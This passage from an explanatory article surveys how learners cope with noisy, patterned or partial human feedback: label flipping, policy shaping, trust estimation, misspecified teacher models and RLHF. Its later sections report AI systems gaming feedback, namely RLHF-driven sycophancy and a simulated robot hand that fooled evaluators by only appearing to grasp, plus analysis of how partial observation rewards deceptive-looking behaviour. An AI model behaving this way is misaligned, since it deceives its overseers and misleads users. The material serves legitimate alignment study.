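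Finally, teachers make more errors when the options are close in value. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, a teacher picks the worse of two options 38% of the time when their values differ by 0.5, but 2% of the time when they differ by 4. A high error rate can therefore mean that the researchers chose difficult pairs. A mistake between close options also does little harm, so two teachers with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm.

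### Why agreement does not prove that teachers are right

Language-model developers often ask people which of two answers is more helpful. They have no answer key for such questions, so they commonly report how often people agree rather than how often they are wrong. Casper and colleagues cite three studies from 2020 to 2022 in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time.

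How often people disagree puts a lower limit on how often they are wrong. If two people choose differently and there is one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. With 63% agreement they differ in 37% of cases, so their average error rate is at least half of that, or 18.5%. With 77% agreement it is at least 11.5%. These limits apply only if there is a right answer, since two people who want different things from a chatbot can disagree without either being wrong.

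Agreement sets no such upper limit. If each of two people is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the probability that they agree is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

This is 79% for both p = 0.88 and p = 0.12, because swapping right and wrong doesn't change the formula. Two teachers who don't know about the ice in the short corridor, and so compare the two corridors correctly only 12% of the time, agree as often as two people who are right 88% of the time.

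Majority voting does not solve this. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* used the majority choice of three online workers for each pair of chatbot answers. If three independent teachers vote this way without knowing about the ice, the majority is right only 4% of the time. Researchers cannot tell from the agreement rate whether they have hired such a group or a well-informed one. They need evidence that does not depend on the group's beliefs, such as a record of how often robots fall in the short corridor.

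## How much random error, silence and doubt can a learner tolerate?

Random error is wrong feedback that is equally likely for every behaviour the teacher judges, as when a teacher who knows the right answer sometimes presses the wrong button. These errors tend to cancel out over many labels, so a learner can tolerate a lot of them, but the number of labels it needs rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half.

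### The arithmetic of flipped labels

Suppose a teacher compares two routes many times and answers wrongly at random in a share e of cases. If each answer for the better route counts as +1 and each answer for the worse route as −1, the average is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. This is 1 if the teacher makes no mistakes, and it stays positive as long as e is below one half, so with enough answers the majority will be right.

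The trouble is that errors shrink this average, while the chance variation around it falls only with the square root of the number of answers. To see the difference as clearly as before, the learner needs about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

times as many labels.

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed, relative to no errors | 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 100 | no number is enough |

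If 20% of answers are wrong, the majority of seven answers is right 97% of the time. If 40% are wrong, it is right only 71% of the time, and reaching 97% takes about 80 answers.

When a teacher's error rate is 50%, binary labels carry no information. Above 50%, they become informative again, but only if the learner knows to reverse them. With that knowledge, a learner can get as much from a teacher who is wrong 90% of the time as from one who is wrong 10% of the time. It cannot tell which of the two it has from how consistent the answers are.

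In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) tested Deep COACH, a neural-network version of the COACH algorithm, on balancing a pole on a moving cart. A scripted teacher gave the wrong rating 40% of the time. With unlimited feedback, the learner still succeeded, though slowly. With limited feedback, its performance fell and it lost some of what it had learned.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a larger test with 300,000 simulated comparisons, of which 33.6% differed from an error-free teacher's answers. The results followed the same trend as with perfect labels, though a little less closely. The paper's theory predicts that trend only with more comparisons than the test used. This teacher followed the Boltzmann-rational model, so it made most of its errors when the options had similar values. Flipping a third of the labels regardless of difficulty would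 probably harm the results more.

### Correcting for a known error rate

A learner that takes every label at face value will underestimate how much better the better option is, even if it ranks the two correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits a language model to people's comparisons without first training a separate reward model. Training reduces a loss L, a number that is large when the model disagrees with a label. The corrected loss for each comparison is

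$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{label as given}) - e\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2e}.$$

Suppose a teacher with an error rate of e = 20% compares the same two answers 100 times and is right 80 times. Each label counts 4/3 for the answer the teacher chose and −1/3 for the other. The better answer gets 80 × 4/3 − 20 × 1/3 = 100 and the worse one gets 20 × 4/3 − 80 × 1/3 = 0, the same totals as if the teacher had made no mistakes.

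With e = 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, and 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones again give corrected totals of 100 and 0. But if the teacher happens to give five more right answers than expected, the better answer's total rises by 25 instead of about 8. The correction removes the bias, but the learner still needs the extra labels. The correction can't be used at e = 50%, because it would require dividing by zero.

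The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. That range looks too low for questions people find hard to judge, given how often annotators disagree.

The learner also has to know the error rate, e. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes the rate is known in its theory, but in practice tunes it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data held back from training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison separately and can reverse labels that look wrong. In its tests, one setting corrected 27% to 85% of the flipped labels, depending on how clear-cut the flips were, and discarded at most 0.05% of the correct ones. The method's advantage over ordinary DPO was smaller when flips depended on features of the options than when they were random.

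### Policy shaping

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, applied similar reasoning to a teacher who says "right" or "wrong" after an action, while the learner also collects rewards of its own. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let d be the number of times the teacher has approved of an action in a given state minus the number of times they have disapproved. The probability that the action is right is

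$$\frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}.$$

With C = 0.8, a surplus of three approvals gives 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98%. With C = 0.6, it gives 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064), or 77%, and the learner would need a surplus of ten to reach 98%. A surplus also builds up more slowly when the teacher is often wrong. On average, the learner needs about 5 labels to reach a surplus of three with C = 0.8, and about 50 to reach one of ten with C = 0.6.

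The formula uses only the difference between the numbers of approvals and disapprovals, so thirteen approvals and ten disapprovals have the same effect as three approvals and no disapprovals. The first record should cast doubt on the assumption that the teacher is right 80% of the time (C = 0.8), but the formula keeps C fixed.

The learner multiplies this probability by the one from its own experience, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the parcel robot estimates from its own trials that there is a 30% chance that the lift is the best route and a 70% chance that the long corridor is. If a teacher with C = 0.8 has approved of the lift three times and said nothing about the corridor, the lift's probability rises to 96%. With C = 0.6, it rises only to 59%.

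Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. On a scale where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher, it scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when the teacher gave perfect feedback after every action. When the teacher rated only half the actions and 80% of the ratings were correct, the scores fell to 0.13 and 0.22. Under those conditions, another method, which turned feedback into a bonus for the chosen action, scored higher in Pac-Man, at 0.25. But when only 55% of the ratings were correct, other methods sometimes did worse than learning without a teacher, whereas policy shaping stayed close to that baseline or above it.

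The researchers also gave the learner a wrong value for C when the true value was 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the learner wasted most of the feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. If the estimate is close to 1, the learner treats an action as almost certainly right after a single approval, and the teacher may not give more feedback soon enough to correct a mistake.

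### What silence means

Policy shaping has a second parameter, L, which is the probability that the teacher says anything after an action. The learner ignores silence, so silence doesn't change d. If the silences are random, they only slow learning, and a teacher who speaks half as often takes twice as long to teach the same thing. Errors slow learning much more. By the arithmetic above, a teacher who rates every action and is wrong 40% of the time provides roughly as much information as one who is always right but rates only one action in 25.

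*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tried the method with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average, the volunteers stayed silent after 30% of the actions. The researchers set C to 0.7 without measuring it. On one board, the learner's average score over 1,000 games was 426 without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the volunteers. On another, the scores were 354, 372 and 413.

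The researchers had expected people to do worse than the simulated teacher. But the simulated teacher knew only one way to win and marked other good moves as bad, while people could approve of several strategies. Every volunteer had played the game before the experiment, so it tested how people give feedback on a task they understand.

To study silence, the researchers told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take it as approval and the other half that he would take it as disapproval. The first instruction lowered the scores to 447 and 371, about the level of the simulated teacher. The second hardly changed them. The researchers also varied how the learner interpreted silence, and treating it as approval worked better, even with volunteers who had been told it would count as disapproval. The researchers caution that part of this benefit came from the choice of videos. Most of the actions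 shown were better than random ones, so a learner that treated every action as approved did better than one that treated every action as disapproved.

A learner can also work out what a particular person's silence means. In He and colleagues' model, each trainer has a preferred action. As the learner's action moves further from the preferred one, the probability of praise falls along a bell curve and the probability of criticism rises. The remaining probability is that the trainer stays silent.

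For example, a trainer might praise the preferred action 80% of the time and criticise the worst action 60% of the time. Silence then follows the preferred action about 20% of the time and the worst about 40%, so it is a mild sign that something is wrong. Another trainer might praise the preferred action 40% of the time and criticise the worst 90% of the time. Silence from this trainer follows the preferred action about 60% of the time and the worst about 10%, so it is a strong sign of approval.

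After each response, the algorithm searches for the preferred actions that best explain all the feedback, averaging over possible rates of praise and criticism. It then updates its estimate of how quickly approval fades with distance from those actions. In the lighting experiment, this method took about six steps per activity. An older algorithm, which was built on the assumption that only the best setting earns praise, took 8.2 steps, and one that scored praise as 1, silence as 0 and criticism as −1 took 14.7. The method by He and colleagues also did best when 40 people used it to train a virtual dog to catch rats.

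The method still beat rival methods with simulated trainers whose habits did not fit the bell curve, as long as the trainers praised the best action most often and criticised it least. People choosing their own lighting meet this condition almost by definition. A teacher who doesn't know about the ice will praise the short corridor most, and so fails to meet it.

### Skipped questions and stated uncertainty

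Letting teachers skip a question is better than making them guess, if they can tell when they don't know the answer. Suppose a teacher knows the answer to 60% of comparisons. If they guess the rest, about 20% of all their labels will be wrong, and the learner will need 2.8 times as many comparisons as it would from a teacher who knew every answer. If they skip the rest, it will need only 1 / 0.6 = 1.7 times as many.

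In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their method with simulated users who gave five kinds of imperfect feedback: random choices, short-sighted judgements, mistakes, skips and "equal" answers. Together these changed 16% of the labels in one test and 28% in another. The method mostly kept its lead over the alternatives, but because the tests mixed all five kinds, they don't show how much harm skips or "equal" answers do by themselves.

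A teacher could also say how sure they are of each label. If those estimates are accurate, the policy-shaping formula shows how much each label should count. A label that is 90% likely to be right multiplies the odds by 9, and one that is 60% likely to be right multiplies them by 1.5. One 90% label therefore outweighs five opposing 60% labels, since 1.5 to the fifth power is about 7.6.

Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, let an adviser say how uncertain their advice was. In their test, a simulated vehicle had to cross a frozen lake on a 12-by-12 grid without falling into a hole. The adviser rated cells from −2 to 2, and the program split each rating into belief, disbelief and uncertainty values that add up to 1. It then combined the rating with the vehicle's existing probability of moving to that cell.

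The vehicle starts with a 25% probability of choosing each of four directions. Under Dagenais and David's formulas, a top rating for one neighbouring cell raises the probability of moving there to 57% if the adviser is certain, 35% if the adviser's uncertainty is 0.5, and 28% if it is 0.8.

Without advice, the vehicle reached the goal about 700 times in 10,000 attempts. With advice on 10% of the cells, it succeeded about 9,800 times when uncertainty was 0, 6,100 times at 0.4 and 1,100 times at 0.8. At uncertainty levels of 0.6 and above, the improvement over no advice was not statistically significant.

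The adviser was one of the researchers and had complete information about the lake, and the uncertainty was set artificially. The experiment therefore measures what a learner loses by giving too little weight to good advice. It doesn't test whether stated doubt protects a learner from bad advice, which is the main reason to ask advisers how sure they are. That protection depends on whether people feel less sure when they are wrong, and in the sorting experiment those who believed the wrong rule didn't hesitate.

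### Estimating reliability without being told

If nobody tells the learner how reliable its teacher is, it can compare the feedback with something it already trusts. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, used the task's own reward, which they assumed to be correct. Their algorithm, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), works as follows:

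1. The robot records each action and the feedback on it, and adds up the total reward at the end of the attempt.
2. For each action and piece of feedback, it remembers the highest total it has ever reached in an attempt that included them.
3. It rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This number is its trust in praise for the action, and 1 minus the number is its trust in criticism.
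4. It keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest.

The teacher who thinks the parcel is for the reception desk praises the robot for leaving it there, which earns −2, and criticises it for using the lift, which earns 16, or the long corridor, which earns 13. When the researchers combined REPaIR with policy shaping, they reversed feedback with a trust of 0.05 or below and kept feedback with a trust of 0.35 or above. The robot would therefore reverse the praise and the criticism of the lift, which both have a trust of 0, and discard the criticism of the long corridor, which has a trust of 1 − 15/18 = 0.17. The method can correct mistakes that are not random because the reward shows what the teacher has misunderstood.

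The learner would still fail on the ice because it remembers the best total for each action. A single lucky crossing of the short corridor, worth 17, would make it fully trust a teacher who praises that route. The simulated test task, putting four objects in one bin and two in another, involved no chance.

In that test, which used no human feedback, the researchers compared policy shaping with REPaIR to policy shaping alone at ten levels of trust. When feedback was correct in 40% of situations, REPaIR beat all ten. When it was correct in 80%, REPaIR beat five and lost to two. They then had a real robot arm learn to grasp a cup, with feedback from a camera system instead of a person. The system lost sight of the cup when the arm was in the way. REPaIR had the highest average score, but with five runs per method the difference was not significant (p = 0.44).

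Li and colleagues' CANDERE-COACH checks the teacher's ratings without access to a reward. It first trains a classifier to predict the teacher's rating of an action, using a small set of feedback known to be correct (25 to 40 examples in the pole-balancing task). It then measures how far each new rating is from the classifier's prediction. If 30% of ratings are known to be wrong, it keeps the 70% closest to the predictions, reverses some of those furthest away, and trains both the policy and the classifier on the resulting set.

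The classifier has to keep learning because, as the policy improves, the learner reaches situations that the first examples did not cover. In one pole-balancing test where 30% of ratings were wrong, continued training raised the share of kept ratings that were correct to about 95%, while a fixed classifier became less accurate.

With a scripted teacher, the method outperformed Deep COACH on three simulated tasks when 30% or 40% of the feedback was wrong. At 40%, however, it was unstable at balancing the pole and did not meet the success standard for landing a spacecraft. When the starting examples also contained errors, it handled error rates of 10% and 20% but began to have trouble at 30%. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people or with errors that depend on the situation. The filter relies on errors being hard to predict, so the classifier may learn to predict a mistake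 that a teacher always makes.

### Weighing several teachers

With several teachers, the learner can use each one to judge the others. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give every teacher a separate version of β in the Boltzmann-rational model and allow it to be negative:

$$P(\text{teacher } k \text{ prefers A over B}) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\alpha_k \times (R(A) - R(B))\big).$$

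The learner follows a teacher's answers when that teacher's α is positive, ignores them when it is near zero and reverses them when it is negative. Training begins with the same positive α for every teacher and a reward model that gives all behaviour the same score. The first updates therefore work like a vote, moving the reward model towards what most teachers prefer. After that, teachers whose answers fit the reward model gain influence. The α of a teacher who answers at random drifts towards zero, and the α of one who consistently contradicts the reward model becomes negative.

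This depends on having more reliable teachers than reversed ones. If every reward and every α changes sign, the formula gives the same probabilities, so the learner cannot tell from comparisons alone which version is true. In simulations with three reliable teachers and one reversed one, the learner found the right reward in all 200 runs, but it found the opposite reward every time when those numbers were swapped. Across all mixtures of ten teachers, it succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, and teachers who answered at random made little difference.

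The method also improved the behaviour of simulated robots. With three reliable teachers and one reversed teacher, a robot arm learned to sweep an object into place in about 85% of attempts, while a standard algorithm that treated all teachers as equally reliable almost never succeeded. A reversed teacher could be more useful than a random one. After 500 comparisons, a walking robot with two reliable, two random and one reversed teacher scored 533, compared with 263 when another random teacher replaced the reversed one. By 3,000 comparisons the difference had largely disappeared.

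All of these teachers were simulated, and the reversed ones always preferred the worse option, but real disagreement is seldom so simple. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenting teacher could override a legitimate minority view. For example, a teacher who wants to keep the lift free for people in wheelchairs might be outvoted, and the robot would then learn to do the opposite of what that teacher asks.

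Kim and colleagues avoid this by grouping people according to what they seem to want. Their method assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their ratings, retrains each group's model and repeats. With 30 simulated users who each rated 50 or 100 clips, three or five group policies generally served users better than a single shared policy or 30 individual ones. But people may also give similar ratings because they share a mistake, not a preference. Teachers who don't know about the ice could form their own group, and the robot would take the short corridor for them.

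### When errors do not cancel

The error rates in these studies are tolerable only because the errors are random or the learner has something else to rely on. Griffith and colleagues explicitly assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that mistakes arise only between what the teacher means and what the learner receives. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Asking again does little to correct such mistakes.

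A learner that has no correct reward, no feedback known to be right and no majority of reliable teachers has to assume that its teacher is right more often than not. The teacher who does not know about the ice may well meet this condition, because they compare the lift with the long corridor correctly and know where the parcel should go. A learner that measured their accuracy on such questions would find it very high, and would then trust them more when they recommend the short corridor.

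## Why do errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones?

A patterned error is wrong feedback that is more likely for some kinds of behaviour than for others. For example, the teacher who does not know about the ice makes errors that all favour the short corridor.

### Two teachers with the same error rate

Suppose two teachers judge ten kinds of comparison, all equally common, and only one kind involves the icy corridor. Both teachers are wrong 10% of the time. The first is careless: she knows all the right answers but presses the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, whatever their kind. The second is ignorant, and always presses the button she means to but wrongly prefers the icy corridor every time.

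With one answer of each kind, the learner can expect to get nine of the ten kinds right from either teacher. With five answers of each kind and a majority vote, it can expect to get 9.9 right from the careless teacher but still only nine from the ignorant one. With unlimited answers, it learns all ten correctly from the careless teacher, but still learns one backwards from the ignorant teacher.

Errors less concentrated than this can still mislead the learner, because it gets a comparison backwards whenever more than half of the teacher's answers to it are wrong. For example, a teacher with an overall error rate of 10% could be wrong 53% of the time on 19% of comparisons and always right on the rest. The learner would then get that 19% backwards.

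Researchers often test a reward model by how well it predicts answers kept out of training. Here, that test favours the model of the ignorant teacher, whose errors do more harm. No model can predict random slips, so even a perfect model of the careless teacher would match only 90% of their answers. A model of the ignorant teacher could match 100%, because it can learn the teacher's mistake.

### Searching for the highest score

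Training makes this worse because the learner looks for the behaviour with the highest score. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one behaviour in 100 and scores the other 99 correctly. A behaviour picked at random has a 1% chance of being an overrated one. If the learner instead generates n candidates and takes the one with the highest score, the chance that it ends up with an overrated behaviour is

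$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

If a reward model overrates one behaviour in 100, the chance that a set of randomly drawn candidates includes at least one overrated behaviour is about 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases, but a more thorough search is more likely to find its mistakes. Underrating one behaviour in 100 would do much less harm, because the learner could usually choose another good one.

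Random errors can also leave some behaviours overrated, and a search will find those too, but only while labels are scarce.

Language models tend to affirm what a user believes instead of giving a more truthful answer. This tendency, called sycophancy, is an example of a patterned error that more data does not fix. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and traces sycophancy to the preferences themselves rather than to the reward model failing to learn them.

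A simplified calculation shows how a mild bias can grow. Say that people choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time, and that the model agreed with users in 20% of its answers before training. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, the reward for agreeing is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Perfect optimisation multiplies the odds of agreeing by

$$e^{0.41/\lambda},$$

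where λ is the weight of the penalty for straying from the original model. With λ = 1, the model agrees 27% of the time after training. With λ = 0.1, it agrees 94% of the time, although people preferred agreement only slightly.

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so the outcome also depends on which other qualities tend to accompany agreement. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, the direction of the change depends on the covariance between agreement and learned reward among the original model's answers. If answers that agree with the user tend to score higher, training makes the model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that developers could penalise agreement if they could detect it reliably. It is less clear whether they could do so without losing the benefits of training on people's preferences.

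### Testing a filter on patterned errors

Methods that remove wrong labels are usually designed for random errors. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested one of them on errors that depend on what the clips contain. They define a non-expert teacher by how often that teacher reverses an expert's answer:

$$P_{\text{non-expert}}(A \text{ over } B) = P_{\text{expert}}(A \text{ over } B)\,(1 - N) + P_{\text{expert}}(B \text{ over } A)\,N.$$

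N is the probability of a reversal, and it can differ from pair to pair. For the careless teacher, N is 0.1 for every pair. For the ignorant teacher, it is 1 for pairs that involve the icy corridor and 0 for the rest. Li and colleagues call the error feature-dependent noise when N depends on features of the clips. They simulated several types:

- Similarity noise: errors are more likely when two clips are alike. The researchers measured likeness either directly or after a neural network had compressed each clip into a short code.
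- Magnitude noise: errors are more likely when the clips differ greatly in some quantity, such as the forces in a robot's joints. The idea is that violent movements look unstable and confuse people.
- Margin noise: errors fall on the pairs that the learner's own reward model scores almost equally.
- Hybrid noise: errors fall where margin noise coincides with similarity or magnitude noise.
- Adversarial noise: errors fall where the filter is least likely to notice them.

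The filter, called RIME, compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps labels that fit it and reverses those that strongly contradict it. A scripted teacher compared clips from three locomotion tasks (a walker, a running half-cheetah and a four-legged robot) and three robot-arm tasks (sweeping an object into place, hammering and pressing a button). The researchers made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong and ran each test five times.

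RIME's final score was lower with patterned errors than with the same rate of random errors in 65 of 96 cases in the locomotion tasks and 49 of 60 in the arm tasks. These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because every type of patterned error at a given rate was compared with the same random-error result, and scores varied a lot between runs. The effect also depended on the task, with patterned errors doing more harm in 30 of 32 cases for the half-cheetah but only 11 of 32 for the walker.

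RIME often coped better with magnitude noise than with random errors, scoring higher in 15 of 24 cases across the six tasks. With 40% of labels wrong in the button task, for example, it scored 2,907 with magnitude noise, 1,238 with random errors and 68 with margin noise. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn that labels are wrong whenever the forces differ greatly, which is easier than finding wrong labels scattered at random. A pattern therefore helps a filter that can recognise it as a pattern of errors. The researchers did not measure how many errors RIME caught, but inferred it from how well the robots performed.

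Margin noise is hard for RIME because its filter lets wrong labels through when the reward model gives each clip about a 50% chance of being preferred, as neither answer contradicts that prediction. Training on a wrong label moves the reward model towards the mistake, which makes later labels with the same mistake look more trustworthy to the filter.

Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, three methods that do not try to remove errors. The table shows the average final scores for the half-cheetah when 40% of labels were wrong.

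| Type of error | RIME (filters labels) | PEBBLE | RUNE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 309 | 234 | 296 | 71 |
| Similarity, measured directly | 270 | 231 | 206 | 93 |
| Magnitude | 114 | 135 | 123 | 136 |
| Margin | 2 | 188 | 211 | 171 |
| Hybrid of similarity and margin | 0.04 | 280 | 240 | 73 |

RIME scored highest with random errors but learned almost nothing with margin noise or the hybrid, while the methods without a filter still made progress.

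Excluding adversarial noise, at least one method without a filter beat RIME in 24 of 28 cases for the half-cheetah, 13 of 28 for the walker and 8 of 28 for the four-legged robot. (The paper's text gives higher shares, but these counts come from its final scores.) RIME therefore came first in 39 of 84 cases with patterned errors (46%), compared with 6 of 12 with random errors (50%). Patterned errors hardly changed how often RIME's filter was the best choice, but they sometimes made it fail completely.

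A separate test showed that errors can do little harm when they fall on nearly equal pairs. The teacher was a small AI model that labelled pairs of images of a pole balancing on a cart. It was wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly about images in which the pole leaned at similar angles. The learner scored −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Confusing two similar angles does not stop a learner from finding out that an upright pole is better than a fallen one.

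The tests used simulated errors, not human teachers, and these errors represent confusion better than false beliefs. A simulated error favours whichever clip of a pair is worse, whereas the teacher who does not know about the ice always errs in favour of the same route. Margin noise and the hybrids are also less realistic than the other error types, because a human teacher would not know which pairs the reward model was unsure about.

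The researchers found a simple remedy, but it requires someone to know what the teacher gets wrong. If the learner is told that errors fall on similar clips, and how common they are, it can ignore the most similar pairs. On the walker, this consistently worked better than RIME alone.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, address a different pattern, in which people judge by different standards. They argue that filters such as RIME treat this as noise in individual labels. Their method trains four versions of the reward and combines them differently for each clip, regardless of who labelled it. With labels from human annotators, it had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, though no method was best on every task. Like Kim and colleagues' grouping of users, it does not protect against a mistake that people share.

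### When the learner has the wrong model of its teacher

A filter built for random errors relies on assumptions about how teachers make mistakes, as does every method that infers a reward from behaviour. A learner's model of its teacher is misspecified if it differs from how the teacher behaves. Theorists have mostly studied misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner infers a reward from demonstrations.

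Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong models of the teacher still lead to the right behaviour when the learner has unlimited data. A learner that assumes its teacher is perfect has no guarantee of learning the right behaviour if the teacher differs from that assumption in any way. The Boltzmann-rational model, by contrast, leads to the right behaviour as long as the teacher takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often in every state. A careless demonstrator who usually takes the lift meets this condition, but one who is unaware of the ice does not. Using the wrong value of β does no harm, since the learner still ranks every policy correctly.

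The guarantee also requires the learner to know how the teacher thinks the environment works. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that a learner without this knowledge could be wrong about which behaviour is best, but they thought a slight mistake about the teacher's beliefs would probably lead to similar behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. However small the mistake about the environment, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of a slightly wrong discount factor.

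One of their examples is a robot on a grid. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. One reward might give 1 point for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another might give −1 for a straight move right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 point under either reward, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. A teacher who believes the floor is slippery would therefore act the same under both. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. If the floor is dry and the learner wrongly assumes the teacher knows this, it could see the teacher try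 to go right and infer the first reward when the teacher has the second, which is the opposite of what the teacher wants.

The result describes the worst case, and a single strange pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. In the parcel robot example, suppose the true chance of a fall in the short corridor is 50%, but the teacher believes it is 40%. The teacher thinks the route is worth 0.6 × 17 − 0.4 × 33 = −3, when it is actually worth −8. The difference of 5 points is the error in the probability (0.1) times the gap between the two outcomes (50 points). A small error in the probability can therefore reverse a large preference only if the rewards are strange enough to put an enormous gap between the outcomes.

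*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion by limiting such cases. It also starts with a negative result, which is that when actions can vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there is a teacher who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but leads the learner to infer a very wrong reward. This teacher is contrived, however, because their behaviour differs from what the learner assumes only at the exact actions the learner recorded.

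Their positive result is that the expected squared error in the reward is at most

$$\frac{2}{c} \times D,$$

where D measures how far the teacher's real behaviour is from the learner's model, averaged over the situations the teacher visits. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward. This requires that only one reward fits the data best, and that both the real and the assumed behaviour are "strongly log-concave", a condition whose strength is the number c. Roughly, the condition means that an action which becomes less attractive as part of the reward increases can't become more attractive again as it increases further. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

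For a teacher with false beliefs about the environment, they show that D is at most proportional to the error in those beliefs. However, the constant of proportionality can be large. It is 800 with four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, so the bound guarantees little unless the beliefs are almost correct.

The experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In simple grid worlds, where moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, simulated teachers underestimated this risk, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the teachers' error. The researchers also collected demonstrations of the game Lunar Lander from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the learner's model came closer to how these people played. But the learner had to infer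 only one number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, so there was little room for the strange rewards in the worst-case proofs.

Skalse and Abate object that more than one reward fits the data in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether log-concavity usually holds. They also point out that two rewards can be numerically close but rank behaviour in opposite orders. These are fair criticisms of the guarantee, but they do not show that large errors are common. The two sets of results are compatible, because a slightly wrong model of the teacher may do little harm when the learner already knows most of the reward, but nothing guarantees this when the reward could be almost anything. In a longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate recommend testing inferred rewards carefully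 and combining demonstrations with other sources of information.

Wrongly modelling the type of error a person makes, not just its size, can do more harm than the error itself. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, the learner inferred the reward far less accurately when it assumed that an irrational person was Boltzmann-rational than when it knew about the irrationality. In one case, a person who looked only four steps ahead went to the one reward they could see. The learner assumed the person had also considered a larger reward further away, and concluded that the two were worth nearly the same.

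## What does a learner learn when its teacher sees only part of what it did?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by having people compare videos of its attempts. The hand instead learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The evaluators knew what a grasp was and would probably have recognised a fake one from the side, but from the camera's position real and fake grasps looked alike. The fix also depended on somebody noticing the trick, and if it had fooled every evaluator, the training would have looked like a success.

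Training tends to find whatever behaviour the teacher overrates, and here the camera angle determined which behaviour that was. The parcel robot's teacher who sees only whether the parcel arrived has a similar problem, and ignores the unseen steps and falls. A more thoughtful teacher would guess what they were, but guessing does not solve the problem.

### How looking good becomes the goal

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed RLHF with a teacher whose only handicap is a limited view. This teacher wants the right thing and knows what every course of behaviour is worth. A comparison works like this:

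1. The learner acts, which produces a full sequence of events, s.
2. The teacher sees only a sequence of observations, o, such as a video from one angle or a log file.
3. The teacher forms a belief B(s | o), which assigns a probability to each sequence of events that might lie behind o.
4. The teacher works out the expected return under that belief, and does the same for the other piece of behaviour.
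5. The teacher chooses between the two according to the Boltzmann-rational model, but with expected returns in place of actual ones.

Standard RLHF fits a reward to these choices as if the teacher had seen everything. Suppose that the same events s always produce the same observations, O(s). With unlimited comparisons, the learner then arrives at

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \times G(s'),$$

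where G is the true return. (It may be off by a constant, which makes no difference to the best policy.) G_obs is how good the behaviour looks to the teacher, so training produces the best-looking policy.

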